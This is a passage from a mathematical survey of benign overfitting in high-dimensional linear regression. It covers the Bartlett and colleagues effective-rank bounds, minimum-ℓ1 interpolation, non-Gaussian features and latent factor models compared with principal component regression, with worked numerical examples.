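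## 2019 to 2020: which feature covariances make fitting noise harmless

The minimum-norm interpolator can keep the signal while spreading out the noise if a few directions in feature space have much more variance than the rest and the signal lies along them. *Harmless interpolation of noisy data in regression* (Muthukumar, Vodrahalli and colleagues, 2019) gives an example that can be solved by hand.

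### Noise spread over aliases

The features in the example are waves on the interval from 0 to 1. Feature j completes j cycles, and the n training points are evenly spaced. Waves whose cycle counts differ by a multiple of n take the same values at those points and are called aliases. If p is a multiple of n, the p features form n groups of p/n aliases each, and features within a group are indistinguishable on the training data.

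Suppose first that the responses are pure noise of variance σ². With only the first n waves, an exact fit gives each wave a coefficient whose expected square is σ²/n. The waves are uncorrelated with variance 1 at a random new point, so the expected excess risk is the sum of these n expected squares, which is σ². With all p waves, the minimum-norm interpolator splits each coefficient evenly among the p/n aliases in its group. Splitting a coefficient into p/n equal parts divides the sum of squares by p/n, so the expected excess risk falls to σ²n/p.

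The same even split ruins a signal. If the response is always 1, the constant feature should have a coefficient of 1, but it gets only n/p. The rest of the weight goes to its aliases, which match it only at the training points. Muthukumar and colleagues call this effect "signal bleed".

When features have unequal variances, the minimum-norm solution relies more on those with large variances, because they can fit the data with smaller coefficients. Muthukumar and colleagues show that each alias's share of the fit is proportional to its variance. If one wave in a group of ten has variance 1,000 and the other nine have variance 1, the strong wave keeps 1,000/1,009 of the signal, or 99.1 percent.

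The strong wave also keeps 99.1 percent of the noise in its group. Suppose there are 100 observations and 1,000 features, and five of the 100 groups contain a strong wave. Each of those five groups adds 0.0098σ² to the excess risk, almost as much as it would without aliases. The other 95 add 0.001σ² each, so the total is 0.144σ². This is close to σ²(k/n + n/p) = 0.15σ² for k = 5 strong directions.

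### The two effective ranks and the threshold k\*

Bartlett and colleagues proved that a sum of this form describes the cost of fitting noise for random features with a very general covariance. Let λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … be the eigenvalues of Σ, and let s_k be the sum of all of them after the first k. In this notation, the two effective ranks defined earlier are

r_k = s_k / λ_{k+1}  and  R_k = s_k² / (λ²_{k+1} + λ²_{k+2} + …).

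The threshold k\* is the smallest k for which r_k is at least bn, where b is a constant that depends only on how heavy the features' tails are. The first k\* directions are strong and the rest are weak, meaning that even the largest variance among the rest is small compared with s_k/n.

If k\* exceeds a certain fixed fraction of n, the expected excess risk is at least a constant times σ². Otherwise the noise contributes, up to constant factors,

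σ²(k\*/n + n/R_{k\*}).

This expression is an upper bound on the excess risk with high probability, and it is also a lower bound on the expected excess risk. The theorem assumes that the features are a linear transformation of independent variables without heavy tails, and that the expected response is linear in the features.

The proof splits **XX**', the matrix whose inverse appears in the formula for the interpolator, into a part from the strong directions and a part from the weak ones. When r_k is at least bn, all n eigenvalues of the weak part are within a constant factor of s_k, just as all n eigenvalues of **XX**' are near tr(Σ) when r₀ is much larger than n. The weak directions therefore affect the fit in the strong directions much like a ridge penalty of size s_k.

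The ridge formula then roughly gives both terms. Along direction i, the training data have a sum of squares of about nλᵢ, so the fit keeps a share nλᵢ/(nλᵢ + s_k) of the least-squares coefficient. The noise along that direction contributes σ²/n times the square of this share to the excess risk. For a strong direction, the share is close to 1 and the contribution is about σ²/n, the same as for any coefficient in least squares when n is large. The k\* strong directions together contribute σ²k\*/n. For a weak direction, the share is only about nλᵢ/s_k, so the contribution is σ²nλᵢ²/s_k², which sums to σ²n/R_k over all the weak directions.

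The lopsided covariance from earlier has r₀ = 2 and r₁ = R₁ = 999. Bartlett and colleagues don't give a numerical value for b, but with 100 observations, any value between 0.02 and 9.99 makes k\* equal to 1. The noise then adds about σ²(1/100 + 100/999), or 0.11σ², to the excess risk.

R_k is at most the number of remaining directions, and equals it only when they all have the same variance. So the smallest value n/R_k can take is essentially n/p. If half of 1,000 weak directions had ten times the variance of the other half, R_k would be 599, and the noise would add as much to the excess risk as it would with 599 directions of equal variance.

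### Fast and slow decay

Whether k\* is small depends on how the eigenvalues decay. Suppose there are infinitely many eigenvalues and each is half the one before. Then the eigenvalues after any point sum to twice the largest of them, so r_k is 2 for every k and never reaches bn. As a result, the excess risk never falls below a constant times σ².

Slower decay helps little. If the eigenvalues fall as 1/i², r_k is about k, so the number of strong directions, k\*, is about bn, and k\*/n doesn't shrink. If they fall as slowly as 1/i, their sum, which is the total variance, is infinite. Bartlett and colleagues found that for a fixed infinite sequence of the form i^(−α) ln^(−β)(i + 1), overfitting is benign only if α is exactly 1 and β is above 1. Even with β = 2, r_k is about k ln k, so k\* is about bn/ln n and the excess risk from noise falls only like 1/ln n.

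When the number of features is large but finite, many more covariances make fitting noise harmless. Bartlett and colleagues take p eigenvalues that decay exponentially and add a small constant ε to each, as independent noise in every feature would. Suppose there are 1,000 observations and 100,000 features, the i-th eigenvalue is 2^(−i) + 0.00001, and b is 1 for illustration. Then k\* is 9 instead of infinite, because after nine directions the added constant accounts for nearly all of the remaining variance. R₉ is about 89,000, so the noise adds roughly σ²(0.009 + 0.011), or 0.02σ², to the excess risk.

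For this family, overfitting is benign exactly when p grows faster than n and the total variance of the floor, pε, is small compared with n but not exponentially small. If the floor is too high, the fit loses too much of the signal. Lowering the floor leaves more of the decaying eigenvalues above it, but halving it raises k\* by only about one, so k\* becomes comparable to n only if the floor is exponentially small in n. Bartlett and colleagues conclude that benign overfitting in linear regression typically occurs in high but finite dimension, and that the infinite-dimensional cases are unusual.

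### How much of the signal survives

A predictor that fits noise with little harm still predicts badly if it loses the signal, as it does with uncorrelated features. Bartlett and colleagues prove an upper bound on the bias of order ‖θ‖²λ₁√(r₀/n) when r₀ is below n, apart from a term that depends on the desired confidence. This bound is small only if r₀ is much smaller than n. They also show that the theorem needs some such condition to cover every θ. When r₀ is large compared with n log(1 + r₀), there are coefficients θ of any given length for which the excess risk is at least a constant times ‖θ‖²λ₁, with probability at least 1/4.

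That bound ignores where the signal lies. Tsigler and Bartlett (2020), in *Benign Overfitting in Ridge Regression*, derived sharper bounds that take each direction separately and allow a ridge penalty λ (written without a subscript, unlike the eigenvalues). Up to constants, and with θᵢ the true coefficient along direction i,

bias ≲ Σ_{i>k} λᵢθᵢ² + ((λ + s_k)/n)² Σ_{i≤k} θᵢ²/λᵢ

variance ≲ σ²(k/n + n Σ_{i>k} λᵢ² / (λ + s_k)²).

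The first sum in the bias is the signal in the weak directions, all of which the fit loses. The other sum is the signal lost from the strong directions. It follows from the same ridge argument, because the fit loses a fraction of about (λ + s_k)/(nλᵢ) of the coefficient along strong direction i. Setting λ to zero gives the interpolator.

The penalty λ and the weak variance s_k enter only through their sum, so the weak features already impose a ridge penalty. λ adds to that penalty, and its best value depends on how large the existing penalty is.

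The upper bounds hold whenever λ and the weak directions together keep the eigenvalues of the weak part within a constant factor of one another. Tsigler and Bartlett prove lower bounds of the same order for a suitable k and independent components. Their lower bound on the bias applies to an average over random signs of the true coefficients, so the bias could be smaller for particular signs.

The gain in sharpness can be large. For the lopsided covariance with 100 observations and a signal of variance 1 along the dominant direction, the older expression for the bias is at least 0.14. The newer one is about 0.0001. (Both omit unspecified constants.)

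These bounds also show what happens as an analyst adds weak features. Suppose there are 100 observations, σ² is 1, and a signal of variance 1 lies along one strong direction whose variance stays at 1,000. Every weak direction has variance 1. The ridge approximation gives the values below. For comparison, always predicting zero has an excess risk of 1.

| Weak directions | Share of signal kept | Bias | Cost of noise | Excess risk |
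|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 99% | 0.000 | 0.110 | 0.110 |
| 5,000 | 95% | 0.002 | 0.029 | 0.031 |
| 20,000 | 83% | 0.028 | 0.012 | 0.040 |
| 100,000 | 50% | 0.250 | 0.004 | 0.254 |
| 400,000 | 20% | 0.640 | 0.001 | 0.641 |

The excess risk is lowest at about 9,000 weak directions and then rises back towards 1. Extra features keep helping up to a larger p if the variance in the strong directions grows with p, as happens when every new feature depends on the same hidden factors.

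### No exact fit avoids the cost

Bartlett and colleagues prove lower bounds showing that no better rate is possible for the minimum-norm interpolator. Muthukumar and colleagues give a short argument that no exact fit, minimum-norm or otherwise, can bring the error from noise much below σ²n/p.

Any coefficients α that fit the training data exactly satisfy **X**α = **X**θ + **ε**, where **ε** lists the n noise terms. Subtracting **X**θ gives **X**(α − θ) = **ε**, so the error α − θ must fit the noise. The excess risk is (α − θ)'Σ(α − θ), which equals the squared length of the transformed error after a change of variables that makes the features uncorrelated with variance 1. The smallest possible excess risk is therefore that of the minimum-norm interpolator when it fits pure noise with these transformed features.

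For Gaussian features with any covariance, the average of that quantity is σ²n/(p − n − 1), the variance formula from the previous section. Even someone who knew θ and chose the exact fit closest to it would have this much excess risk on average. If p stays at ten times n, this excess risk does not vanish as n grows. Muthukumar and colleagues prove a lower bound of the same order, σ²n/p, for non-Gaussian features without heavy tails, and a bound weaker by a factor of log n for bounded features.

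They also construct an exact fit that comes close to this limit for uncorrelated Gaussian features when only k of the p true coefficients are nonzero. It first estimates the coefficients with a good sparse method, which need not fit the data exactly. It then adds the smallest correction, in sum of squares, that makes the fit exact. The excess risk is of order

σ²(k ln(p/k)/n + n/p),

which no exact fit can improve on by more than a constant factor in the worst case. But the sparse estimate from the first step already achieves order σ²k ln(p/k)/n. The correction only adds the n/p, so here interpolation is a small surcharge on a method that worked without it.

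### Exact fits that minimise other norms

The minimum-norm interpolator's error from fitting noise falls as quickly as n/p because minimising the sum of squared coefficients spreads the fit over many features. Basis pursuit, which minimises the sum of absolute values (the ℓ1 norm), concentrates the fit, generally giving nonzero coefficients to exactly n features. It can recover the true coefficients exactly if they are sparse and the responses contain no noise, which the minimum-norm interpolator cannot do with uncorrelated features.

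Muthukumar and colleagues proved that, with noise of variance σ², any exact fit that uses only n of p uncorrelated Gaussian features can have an excess risk of at least order σ²/ln(p/n), even when there is no signal. Even if the method picks the n columns that best match the noise, it needs fairly large coefficients to fit the noise with so few columns. Their proof shows that the largest eigenvalue of any n × n selection of columns is at most of order n ln(p/n). The squared coefficients must then add up to at least the squared length of the noise, about nσ², divided by that eigenvalue.

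Whether basis pursuit could actually reach this rate remained open until Wang, Donhauser and Yang (2021), in *Tight bounds for minimum l1-norm interpolation of noisy data*, proved that its excess risk is

σ²/ln(p/n),

with an error of at most order σ²/ln(p/n)^(3/2). This disproved a published conjecture that the excess risk would not vanish. The result is for uncorrelated Gaussian features and sufficiently sparse true coefficients. It also requires p to exceed n by a factor of order log² n or more, without growing as fast as an exponential in n.

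Because of the logarithm, the formula's value falls slowly as features are added. With 100 observations and 10,000 features, the formula gives 0.22σ², while the sum-of-squares interpolator's excess risk from noise is about 0.01σ². With a million features, the formula still gives 0.11σ². Reaching 0.01σ² would take e¹⁰⁰ features per observation.

Basis pursuit can still be the better predictor. One simulation by Wang and colleagues used 400 observations, 20,000 features and a single nonzero coefficient of 1. With σ² = 1, the leading term for basis pursuit is 0.26. For the sum-of-squares interpolator, the exact formula gives a noise term of only 0.02 but a bias term of 0.98, so its excess risk is about the same as that of predicting zero. Wang and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between sensitivity to noise and a bias towards the right structure.

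Most norms give no explicit formula for the interpolator, so the eigenvalue calculations above don't carry over. Koehler, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators*, instead bounded the risk of all sufficiently small exact fits at once, for Gaussian features. For the sum-of-squares norm, every exact fit of length at most B, where B is at least ‖θ‖, has a full risk of at most about

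B²s_k/n,

provided that k is small compared with n and the weak directions have a high effective rank. They also show that the shortest exact fit has length at most about ‖θ‖ + σ√(n/s_k). Substituting this for B gives a risk of at most about

(σ + ‖θ‖√(s_k/n))².

The bound approaches the noise variance σ² if ‖θ‖²s_k/n tends to zero. Small fitted coefficients therefore explain benign overfitting when the true coefficients are also small compared with √(n/s_k). With uncorrelated features and a signal of fixed strength, the true coefficients are not that small, which is why small fitted coefficients did not help in that case.

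The bound also applies to exact fits whose coefficient vector is slightly longer than the minimum. Allowing a vector 10 percent longer raises the bound by 21 percent, so a training algorithm doesn't have to find the exact minimum. Koehler and colleagues extended the effective ranks to arbitrary norms and used them to give what they believed were the first proofs that basis pursuit can, in particular settings, be consistent while fitting noise.

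Kur and Pathak (2026), in *Minimum Norm Interpolation via The Local Theory of Banach Spaces*, rederived the sharp rate for basis pursuit geometrically, using the convex hull of the p columns of **X** and their negatives. The smallest sum of absolute coefficients that fits the data exactly is the factor by which this n-dimensional solid must be scaled to reach the response vector **y**. For Gaussian features with p much larger than n, the solid is close to a ball, and the rate follows from estimates of its shape. Their proof avoids the Gaussian-specific comparison theorem used in the earlier proof, but it still assumes Gaussian features.

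### Features that are not Gaussian

For the sum-of-squares norm, the Gaussian assumption matters little. Bartlett and colleagues assumed independent components without heavy tails, and Tsigler and Bartlett proved their main upper bound without assuming independence. *Benign overfitting without concentration* (Shang, 2021) gave a sufficient condition that allows heavy-tailed features, as long as the feature vector is not too likely to be close to zero. These extensions matter for neural networks because, as Bartlett and colleagues point out, their theorem does not cover the linear approximation to a very wide network, whose features are not a linear transformation of independent variables.

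Results for other norms relied much more heavily on Gaussian features until Barzilai and Shamir developed a method for independent features without heavy tails. Newer training algorithms such as Adam partly motivated their work. In some settings, Adam tends towards the exact fit with the smallest maximum coefficient rather than the one with the smallest sum of squares.

Consider exact fits that minimise the sum of |coefficient|^a, for some a above 1. Suppose that a fixed number of strong features carry the signal and m weak features each have variance v. Ignoring logarithms, Barzilai and Shamir prove that overfitting is benign if

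v·m^(2/b) ≪ n ≪ m^min(2/b, 1),  where 1/a + 1/b = 1.

For a = 2 this becomes vm ≪ n ≪ m. The weak features must have little total variance compared with n, but there must be many more of them than observations, which agrees with Bartlett and colleagues' result. As a approaches 1, m must be much larger. It has to be well above n^1.5 for a = 1.5 and n^5.5 for a = 1.1. With 100 observations, these thresholds are 1,000 and 100 billion. These conditions are sufficient, but the paper doesn't claim that they are necessary.

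The proof explains why such different norms can behave alike. The weak features have to fit whatever the strong features leave unexplained. When a is above 1 and there are enough weak features, the norm needed to fit n residuals is nearly proportional to the residuals' Euclidean length, the square root of their sum of squares. When the weak features have low variance, their contribution dominates the total norm, so minimising the norm is close to running least squares on the strong features.

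The argument fails at a = 1, as the counterexample behind Barzilai and Shamir's σ² log n result shows. Its features are coin flips, each equal to plus or minus a fixed number, and there are so many that every possible pattern of n signs appears among the columns. The smallest ℓ1 norm that fits the residuals is then proportional to the largest residual. Basis pursuit therefore chooses the strong coefficient to minimize the largest residual, so a few extreme noise terms determine it. For a suitable noise distribution, the excess risk is at least σ² ln(n)/9 with probability at least 1/5, even though the true coefficients are all zero. With Gaussian features of the same covariance, overfitting would be benign.

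The counterexample requires more than 2n·2ⁿ features, which is about 2 × 10¹²³ for the 400 observations in the simulations of Wang and colleagues. It therefore does not conflict with those simulations, in which coin-flip features followed the Gaussian rate closely.

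## 2020: where the n/p term comes from when a few hidden factors drive the data

In the latent factor model, each new feature that loads on the K factors adds to the variance in the strong directions, so the fit keeps the signal as p grows. For Gaussian data, the formula of Bartlett and colleagues with k\* = K already gives an excess risk from noise of about σ²(K/n + n/p). Bunea and colleagues derived both terms directly from the factor model, without assuming Gaussian data, and added a bias bound better suited to the model. The argument is easiest to follow if we first assume that the features have no noise.

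### Features without noise

Suppose E is zero, so X = AZ. The training factors, which the analyst never sees, form an n × K table **Z**. The training features are then **X** = **Z**A', so each training row is a linear combination of the K columns of A.

These rows span only K dimensions. K is less than n, so in general no coefficients fit n noisy responses exactly. The minimum-norm predictor is now the smallest of the coefficient vectors that minimise the squared training error. It is still a linear combination of training rows, so α̂ = Ac for some list c of K numbers. Its prediction for a new observation is

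X'α̂ = Z'A'Ac = Z'b,  where b = A'Ac.

If A has rank K, then A'A is invertible and each b corresponds to exactly one c. Choosing α̂ to minimise the training error is therefore the same as choosing b to minimise the squared distance between **Z**b and **y**, which is ordinary least squares on the hidden factors. The analyst obtains exactly the predictions of someone who had observed the factors, without knowing A or even K. (PCR with K components gives the same coefficients here.)

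For Gaussian factors, the average excess risk is therefore the σ²K/(n − K − 1) given earlier, or 0.026σ² with 10 factors and 400 observations. Without the Gaussian assumption, Bunea and colleagues prove that the excess risk is at most of order σ²K log n/n with high probability, and that its average over the response noise is at least of order σ²K/n. Neither bound depends on p. Any K noiseless features with linearly independent loadings determine the factors exactly, so further noiseless features add no information.

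### Feature noise makes an exact fit possible

With feature noise, the training features are **X** = **Z**A' + **E**, where **E** is the n × p matrix of noise terms. If r_e(Σ_E) is much larger than n, **EE**' is close to tr(Σ_E) times the identity matrix, for the same reason that **XX**' was close to tr(Σ) times the identity in the proof of the null-risk theorem.

How close **EE**' is to a multiple of the identity depends on p/n. For independent Gaussian noise of variance 1, the eigenvalues of **EE**' lie roughly between (√p − √n)² and (√p + √n)². With 400 observations, this range is 1,870 to 6,930 for 4,000 features and 144,400 to 176,400 for 160,000 features.

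The interpolator's formula contains **XX**' instead of **EE**', and the factors could in principle cancel some of the noise. To see why they cannot cancel much, take any n weights v whose squares add up to 1. The weighted sum of the training rows is

**X**'v = A(**Z**'v) + **E**'v,

and its squared length is v'**XX**'v. The factor part lies in the K-dimensional space spanned by the columns of A, so it can cancel noise only there. The other p − K directions contain nothing but noise, with a total variance of at least tr(Σ_E) − Kλ₁(Σ_E). This is nearly all of tr(Σ_E) when r_e(Σ_E) is much larger than K.

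So with high probability, all n eigenvalues of **XX**' are at least a constant times tr(Σ_E), which makes **XX**' invertible and lets the minimum-norm predictor fit every training response exactly. Bunea and colleagues set aside the K directions in which the features vary most, instead of the columns of A, but the idea is the same.

### How fitted noise becomes n/p

The response noise **ε** in the training data adds g = **X**'(**XX**')⁻¹**ε** to the fitted coefficients. The sum of squares of g averages σ² tr((**XX**')⁻¹), which is σ² times the sum of the reciprocals of the n eigenvalues. Each reciprocal is at most a constant over tr(Σ_E). Writing ≲ for "at most a constant times", we get

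average of ‖g‖² ≲ σ²n/tr(Σ_E).

On a new observation with features X = AZ + E, the fitted noise changes the prediction by E'g + Z'A'g. For given coefficients g, the mean square of E'g is g'Σ_Eg, which is at most λ₁(Σ_E)‖g‖². Its average over the training noise therefore satisfies

mean square of E'g ≲ σ²n · λ₁(Σ_E)/tr(Σ_E) = σ²n/r_e(Σ_E).

If the feature noise is uncorrelated and has the same variance in every feature, then r_e(Σ_E) = p and the result is σ²n/p. A new observation's feature noise is independent of the training noise that shaped g, so its p small contributions mostly cancel, as in the coin-flip example.

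The size of the feature noise cancels out, leaving only the number of directions over which the noise spreads. Making all the feature noise ten times larger multiplies tr(Σ_E) by 100, which divides the bound on ‖g‖² by 100, because larger noise terms can reproduce the same response noise with smaller coefficients. But it also multiplies λ₁(Σ_E) by 100, because the new observation's feature noise is larger too.

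The n/p term remains however small the feature noise becomes, because the interpolator puts large coefficients on that noise to fit the part of the responses that the factors can't. The term disappears only when the noise is exactly zero, because an exact fit is then no longer possible.

The other part of the change, Z'A'g, gives the K/n term. Since g reproduces the response noise exactly, **X**g = **ε**, which we can rearrange as

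**Z**A'g = **ε** − **E**g.

The left side lies in the K-dimensional space spanned by the columns of **Z**, so the factors can account for only K of the n dimensions of the response noise. The feature noise has to account for the other n − K. Bunea and colleagues show that the mean square of Z'A'g is of order σ²K/n, the same order as for least squares on the factors.

### The full bound

Their main theorem combines these two terms with a bound on the bias:

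R(α̂) − σ² ≲ (β'Σ_Zβ/ξ) · r_e(Σ_E)/n + σ²n log n/r_e(Σ_E) + σ²K log n/n.

It holds with probability at least 1 − c/n for some constant c, under these conditions:

- The n observations are independent draws from the factor model.
- A and Σ_Z have full rank K.
- The factors and the response noise do not have heavy tails, and the feature noise is a linear transformation of independent variables without heavy tails.
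- n exceeds a constant times K, and r_e(Σ_E) exceeds a constant times n.

The last condition limits the theorem to data with clearly more features than observations, so it does not cover the peak near p = n. The bound also holds for the excess risk over the best linear predictor, because that excess is never larger than the excess over the oracle risk σ².

The first term of the bound comes from fitting the signal. Let h be the coefficients that the interpolator would have if the responses contained no noise. Then **X**h = **Z**β, so

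**Z**(A'h − β) = −**E**h.

If the features had no noise either, A'h would equal β and the prediction would be perfect. Feature noise in the training data moves A'h away from β, and Bunea and colleagues show that the resulting error is at most of order ‖h‖² tr(Σ_E)/n. They also show that ‖h‖² is at most of order β'(A'A)⁻¹β, the squared length of the shortest coefficient vector that recovers the signal from noiseless features. Substituting this into the error bound gives a quantity no larger than the first term.

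The factor β'Σ_Zβ/ξ in that term is the earlier bound on the gap between the best linear predictor and the oracle. The theorem multiplies it by r_e(Σ_E)/n, which is greater than 1. Spreading the feature noise over more directions therefore reduces the error from fitting response noise but raises the bound on the bias, unless ξ increases too.

Whether ξ increases depends on the loadings. Suppose that the factor and feature-noise variances stay fixed, r_e(Σ_E) is of order p and β'Σ_Zβ is at most of order K. If every factor affects a fixed share of the features, ξ is of order p and the bias term is of order K/n. If each factor affects only its own block of p/K features, ξ is of order p/K and the theorem becomes

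R(α̂) − σ² ≲ K²/n + σ²(n/p + K/n) log n.

With 10 factors and 400 observations, K/n is 0.025 and K²/n is 0.25. The block structure does not change the error from fitting response noise, but the bound on the bias is ten times larger.

The factor log n enters when Bunea and colleagues turn an average over the response noise into a statement that holds with high probability. It matters at realistic sizes, since ln 400 is about 6. Bing and colleagues later derived a version of the bound for K up to a constant times n/log n, in which the two noise terms are

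σ²(K + log n)/n + σ²n/r_e(Σ_E).

Here the n/r_e term has no logarithm at all, and log n is only added to K.

### An example with 400 observations

As an example, suppose that n = 400, K = 10 and A'A = pI, that all factor and noise terms are uncorrelated with variance 1, and that every entry of β is 1. Then r_e(Σ_E) = ξ = p. The table below gives the error terms without constants and logarithms. Its last column is the gap K/(1 + p) derived earlier.

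| p | K/n | n/p | Cost of fitting noise | Gap to the oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 0.025 | 0.1 | 0.125 | 0.0025 |
| 16,000 | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.05 | 0.0006 |
| 160,000 | 0.025 | 0.0025 | 0.0275 | 0.00006 |

For comparison, always predicting zero has an excess risk of 10. The theorem's bias term is 0.025 in every row, but this overstates the bias. A sharper calculation gives about K/n², or 0.00006, plus the gap.

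The n/p term falls as p grows, so fitting the data exactly does less harm with more features. Increasing the number of features from 4,000 to 16,000 reduces the error from fitting noise by 0.075. Increasing it further to 160,000 reduces the error by only another 0.0225, and no number of features brings this error below K/n = 0.025.

The term also adds to the risk, on top of the K/n that least squares on the factors would have. Bing and colleagues attribute this extra variance to the interpolator's use of the full data matrix instead of a low-dimensional projection. At p = n²/K, which is 16,000 here, the exact fit has roughly twice as much error from noise as least squares on the factors.

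When p is below n, noise adds about σ²p/n to the excess risk of ordinary least squares, so it adds about as much for the interpolator with 4,000 features as for least squares with 50. But with the same pattern of loadings, the gap to the oracle is 10/51, or 0.196, for 50 features and only 0.0025 for 4,000. The interpolator predicts better here mainly because 4,000 features contain more information about the factors.

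Collecting more observations lowers K/n but raises n/p. For fixed K and p, the sum K/n + n/p is smallest at n = √(Kp). With K = 10 and p = 4,000, the minimum is 0.1, at n = 200. At n = 400 the sum is 0.125, so an interpolator can predict worse after its training data doubles, even though p is still ten times n.

Bunea and colleagues ran a simulation with the same kind of loadings, the same unit variances and every entry of β equal to 1. The number of factors, K, rose from 16 to 64, n was K^1.5 rounded down, rising from 64 to 512, and p rose from 33 to 4,066. Once p exceeded n, the excess risk fell towards zero. This agrees with the theorem, but the curve doesn't isolate the effect of adding features, because K/n also halved, from 0.25 to 0.125. At the last point n/p is 0.126, so the two noise terms are about equal. A stronger test of the n/p term would hold n and K fixed and vary only p.

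### Small coefficients with useful predictions

The interpolator's coefficients shrink towards zero in this model, as they do with uncorrelated features. Bunea and colleagues prove that, with high probability,

‖α̂‖² ≲ β'Σ_Zβ/λ_K(AΣ_ZA') + σ²n log n/tr(Σ_E).

(Their lemma has r_e(Σ_E) in place of tr(Σ_E), but the proof gives the trace. The two are equal when λ₁(Σ_E) = 1.)

In the example, the best linear predictor has coefficients α\* = Aβ/(1 + p). Their squares add up to about K/p, which is 0.0025 with 4,000 features. The coefficients that fit the response noise have squares that add up to about n/p, or 0.1, so most of the length of α̂ comes from noise.

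The signal part of the coefficients lies along the factor directions, where the features have a variance of 4,001. Multiplying this by the sum of squares of the signal coefficients, 0.0025, gives predictions with a variance of about 10, close to the variance of the signal itself. The fitted noise lies mostly along directions of variance 1, so it adds a mean square of only about 0.125 to the predictions. The signal therefore contributes about 80 times as much as the noise to the variance of the predictions, even though the noise coefficients have 40 times the sum of squares.

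This also shows why the null-risk theorem doesn't apply. Its proof requires λ₁(Σ)‖α̂‖² to be small, but here λ₁(Σ) grows in proportion to p, which offsets the shrinking coefficients. The effective rank of the features is about 11 for every p in the table, far below the 400 observations.

### The response has to depend on the factors

A factor structure in the features is not enough for these results. Suppose the features still follow X = AZ + E, but the response is y = X'θ + η for some coefficients θ and independent noise η. Bunea and colleagues argue that the bias then generally remains unless the length of θ tends to zero.

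For example, suppose the response is the first feature plus noise of variance 1, and the first feature's squared loadings add up to 10. The first feature then has variance 11, with 10 from the factors and 1 from its own noise. The interpolator recovers the factor part well because thousands of other features carry information about the same factors. But no other feature carries information about the first feature's own noise. That part of the signal lies almost entirely in the weak directions, where the interpolator keeps only a fraction of about n/p.

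The resulting bias is about 1 − n/p, so it rises slightly as features are added, from 0.9 with 4,000 features to 0.9975 with 160,000. The covariance of the features is the same as before, and so is the excess risk from fitting response noise. The predictor still does much better than predicting zero, which has an excess risk of 11 here, but its excess risk does not tend to zero.

Under the factor model, the response contains no such signal. The best coefficients, Aβ/(1 + p), are a combination of the columns of A, so they lie entirely in the strong directions. If the data are also Gaussian, the factor model is a special case of y = X'θ + η with θ = α\*, and the length of α\* tends to zero as the number of features grows. Bunea and colleagues point out that this would be an odd assumption about a generic θ, though it follows naturally from the factor model.

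The original argument for this contrast relied, as they acknowledge, on an upper bound for the bias, which cannot prove that the bias is large. The one-feature example shows directly that the bias can be large.

### Copied features and irrelevant features

The n/p term depends on p only through r_e(Σ_E), so adding features doesn't always reduce it. Suppose an analyst has 4,000 features and includes each one four times, so that p is 16,000. The trace of Σ_E becomes four times larger, but so does its largest eigenvalue, because the four copies of each feature have the same noise. So r_e(Σ_E) remains 4,000 and n/r_e(Σ_E) remains 0.1, while n/p falls to 0.025.

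Replacing each feature with four identical copies doesn't change the interpolator's predictions. It multiplies **XX**' by four, so the formula for α̂ gives each copy a quarter of the original coefficient, and the four copies together contribute what the original feature did. A new feature can reduce the error from fitting noise only if it has noise of its own, though its loadings can be identical to those of an existing feature.

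A new feature can lower the excess risk even if it carries no information about the factors. Suppose the analyst instead adds 12,000 columns of independent random numbers with variance 1. Then r_e(Σ_E) is 16,000, and the n/p term falls to 0.025. ξ stays at 4,000, so the theorem's bias term rises from 0.025 to 0.1. But that term is a loose bound, and the ridge approximation used earlier gives a bias of only about 0.001. Including the gap to the oracle, the total excess risk falls from about 0.13 to about 0.05.

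So the n/p term can fall even when the added features are uninformative. The random columns leave the gap to the oracle at 10/4,001, whereas 12,000 genuine measurements of the factors would reduce it to 10/16,001.

The theorem's r_e(Σ_E) can also exaggerate the error from fitting noise. If one of the 4,000 features has a noise variance of 100 and the others have a noise variance of 1, r_e(Σ_E) is 4,099/100, or about 41. This is below n, so the theorem does not apply, even though a single noisy feature can hardly ruin the predictions. For Gaussian data, the ranks of Bartlett and colleagues handle this case better. Counting the noisy feature as an eleventh strong direction gives an error from fitting noise of about 11/400 + 400/3,989, or 0.128, compared with 0.125 without the noisy feature.

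### Comparison with the 2019 bound

Bunea and colleagues compared their theorem with the 2019 bound of Bartlett and colleagues for Gaussian data, assuming that the K signal eigenvalues are similar in size and so are the feature-noise eigenvalues. The variance terms have the same order in both bounds, so the new bound improves only the bias term. If ξ is of order p and β'Σ_Zβ is of order K, the new bias bound is of order K/n, and the old one is at least of order K/√n. In the example with 400 observations and 10 factors, K/n is 0.025 and K/√n is 0.5.

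If K grows like n^(3/4), the new bias bound is of order n^(−1/4), which tends to zero, while the old one is of order n^(1/4) or larger, which diverges. With 10,000 observations and 1,000 factors, these orders are 0.1 and 10. Both bounds apply to the same predictor, so the old one is too loose in this case.

More generally, when β'Σ_Zβ is of order K, only the new bound is informative for ξ between about Kp/n and K²p/n. With 4,000 features, 400 observations and 10 factors, this range is 100 to 1,000. The model in which each factor affects its own block of p/K features has ξ = 400, which is within the range.

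The older theorem also assumes that the expected response is linear in the features, which the factor model does not generally imply. Suppose the only factor is a coin flip, +1 or −1, and each feature equals the factor plus its own Gaussian noise. The expected response is then an S-shaped function of the features' sum, because once the sum is large enough to make the factor almost certainly +1, increasing it further changes little. The theorem of Bunea and colleagues covers this case because it bounds the error of the linear interpolator without requiring the best possible predictor to be linear.

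## 2020 to 2021: comparison with principal component regression

In the example with 400 observations, ten factors and 4,000 features, fitting noise adds about 0.125 to the interpolator's risk, of which only 0.025 comes from estimating the ten factor coefficients. PCR with ten components estimates just those ten coefficients, so an analyst who suspects a factor structure could use it to avoid most of the remaining 0.1. Bing and colleagues proved a single risk bound that covers both methods and used it to work out how much PCR lowers the risk.

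### One bound for both methods

PCR and the interpolator both run least squares on linear combinations of the features, choosing the solution with the smallest norm if several fit equally well. PCR takes the weights in these combinations from the top eigenvectors of the training covariance, while the interpolator uses the original features. The bound holds for any weights that depend on the training features but not on the training responses. Weights that span the same space give the same predictions, so choosing weights amounts to choosing a subspace to project the features onto.

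The bound depends on the subspace through three quantities:

- k, the rank of the projected training data, which is the number of coefficients that the method really fits.
- η, the smallest nonzero eigenvalue of the projected data's covariance, or the weakest signal kept.
- ψ, the largest eigenvalue of the covariance of what the projection removes, or the strongest signal discarded.

It also contains a noise level δ, which equals λ₁(Σ_E) + tr(Σ_E)/n up to a constant. This is roughly the largest variance that feature noise alone can produce along any direction of the training data. If η is at least of order δ, the bound is

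R(α̂) − σ² ≲ (σ²/n)(kλ₁(Σ_E)/η + min(K, k) + log n) + (δ + ψ)β'(A'A)⁻¹β.

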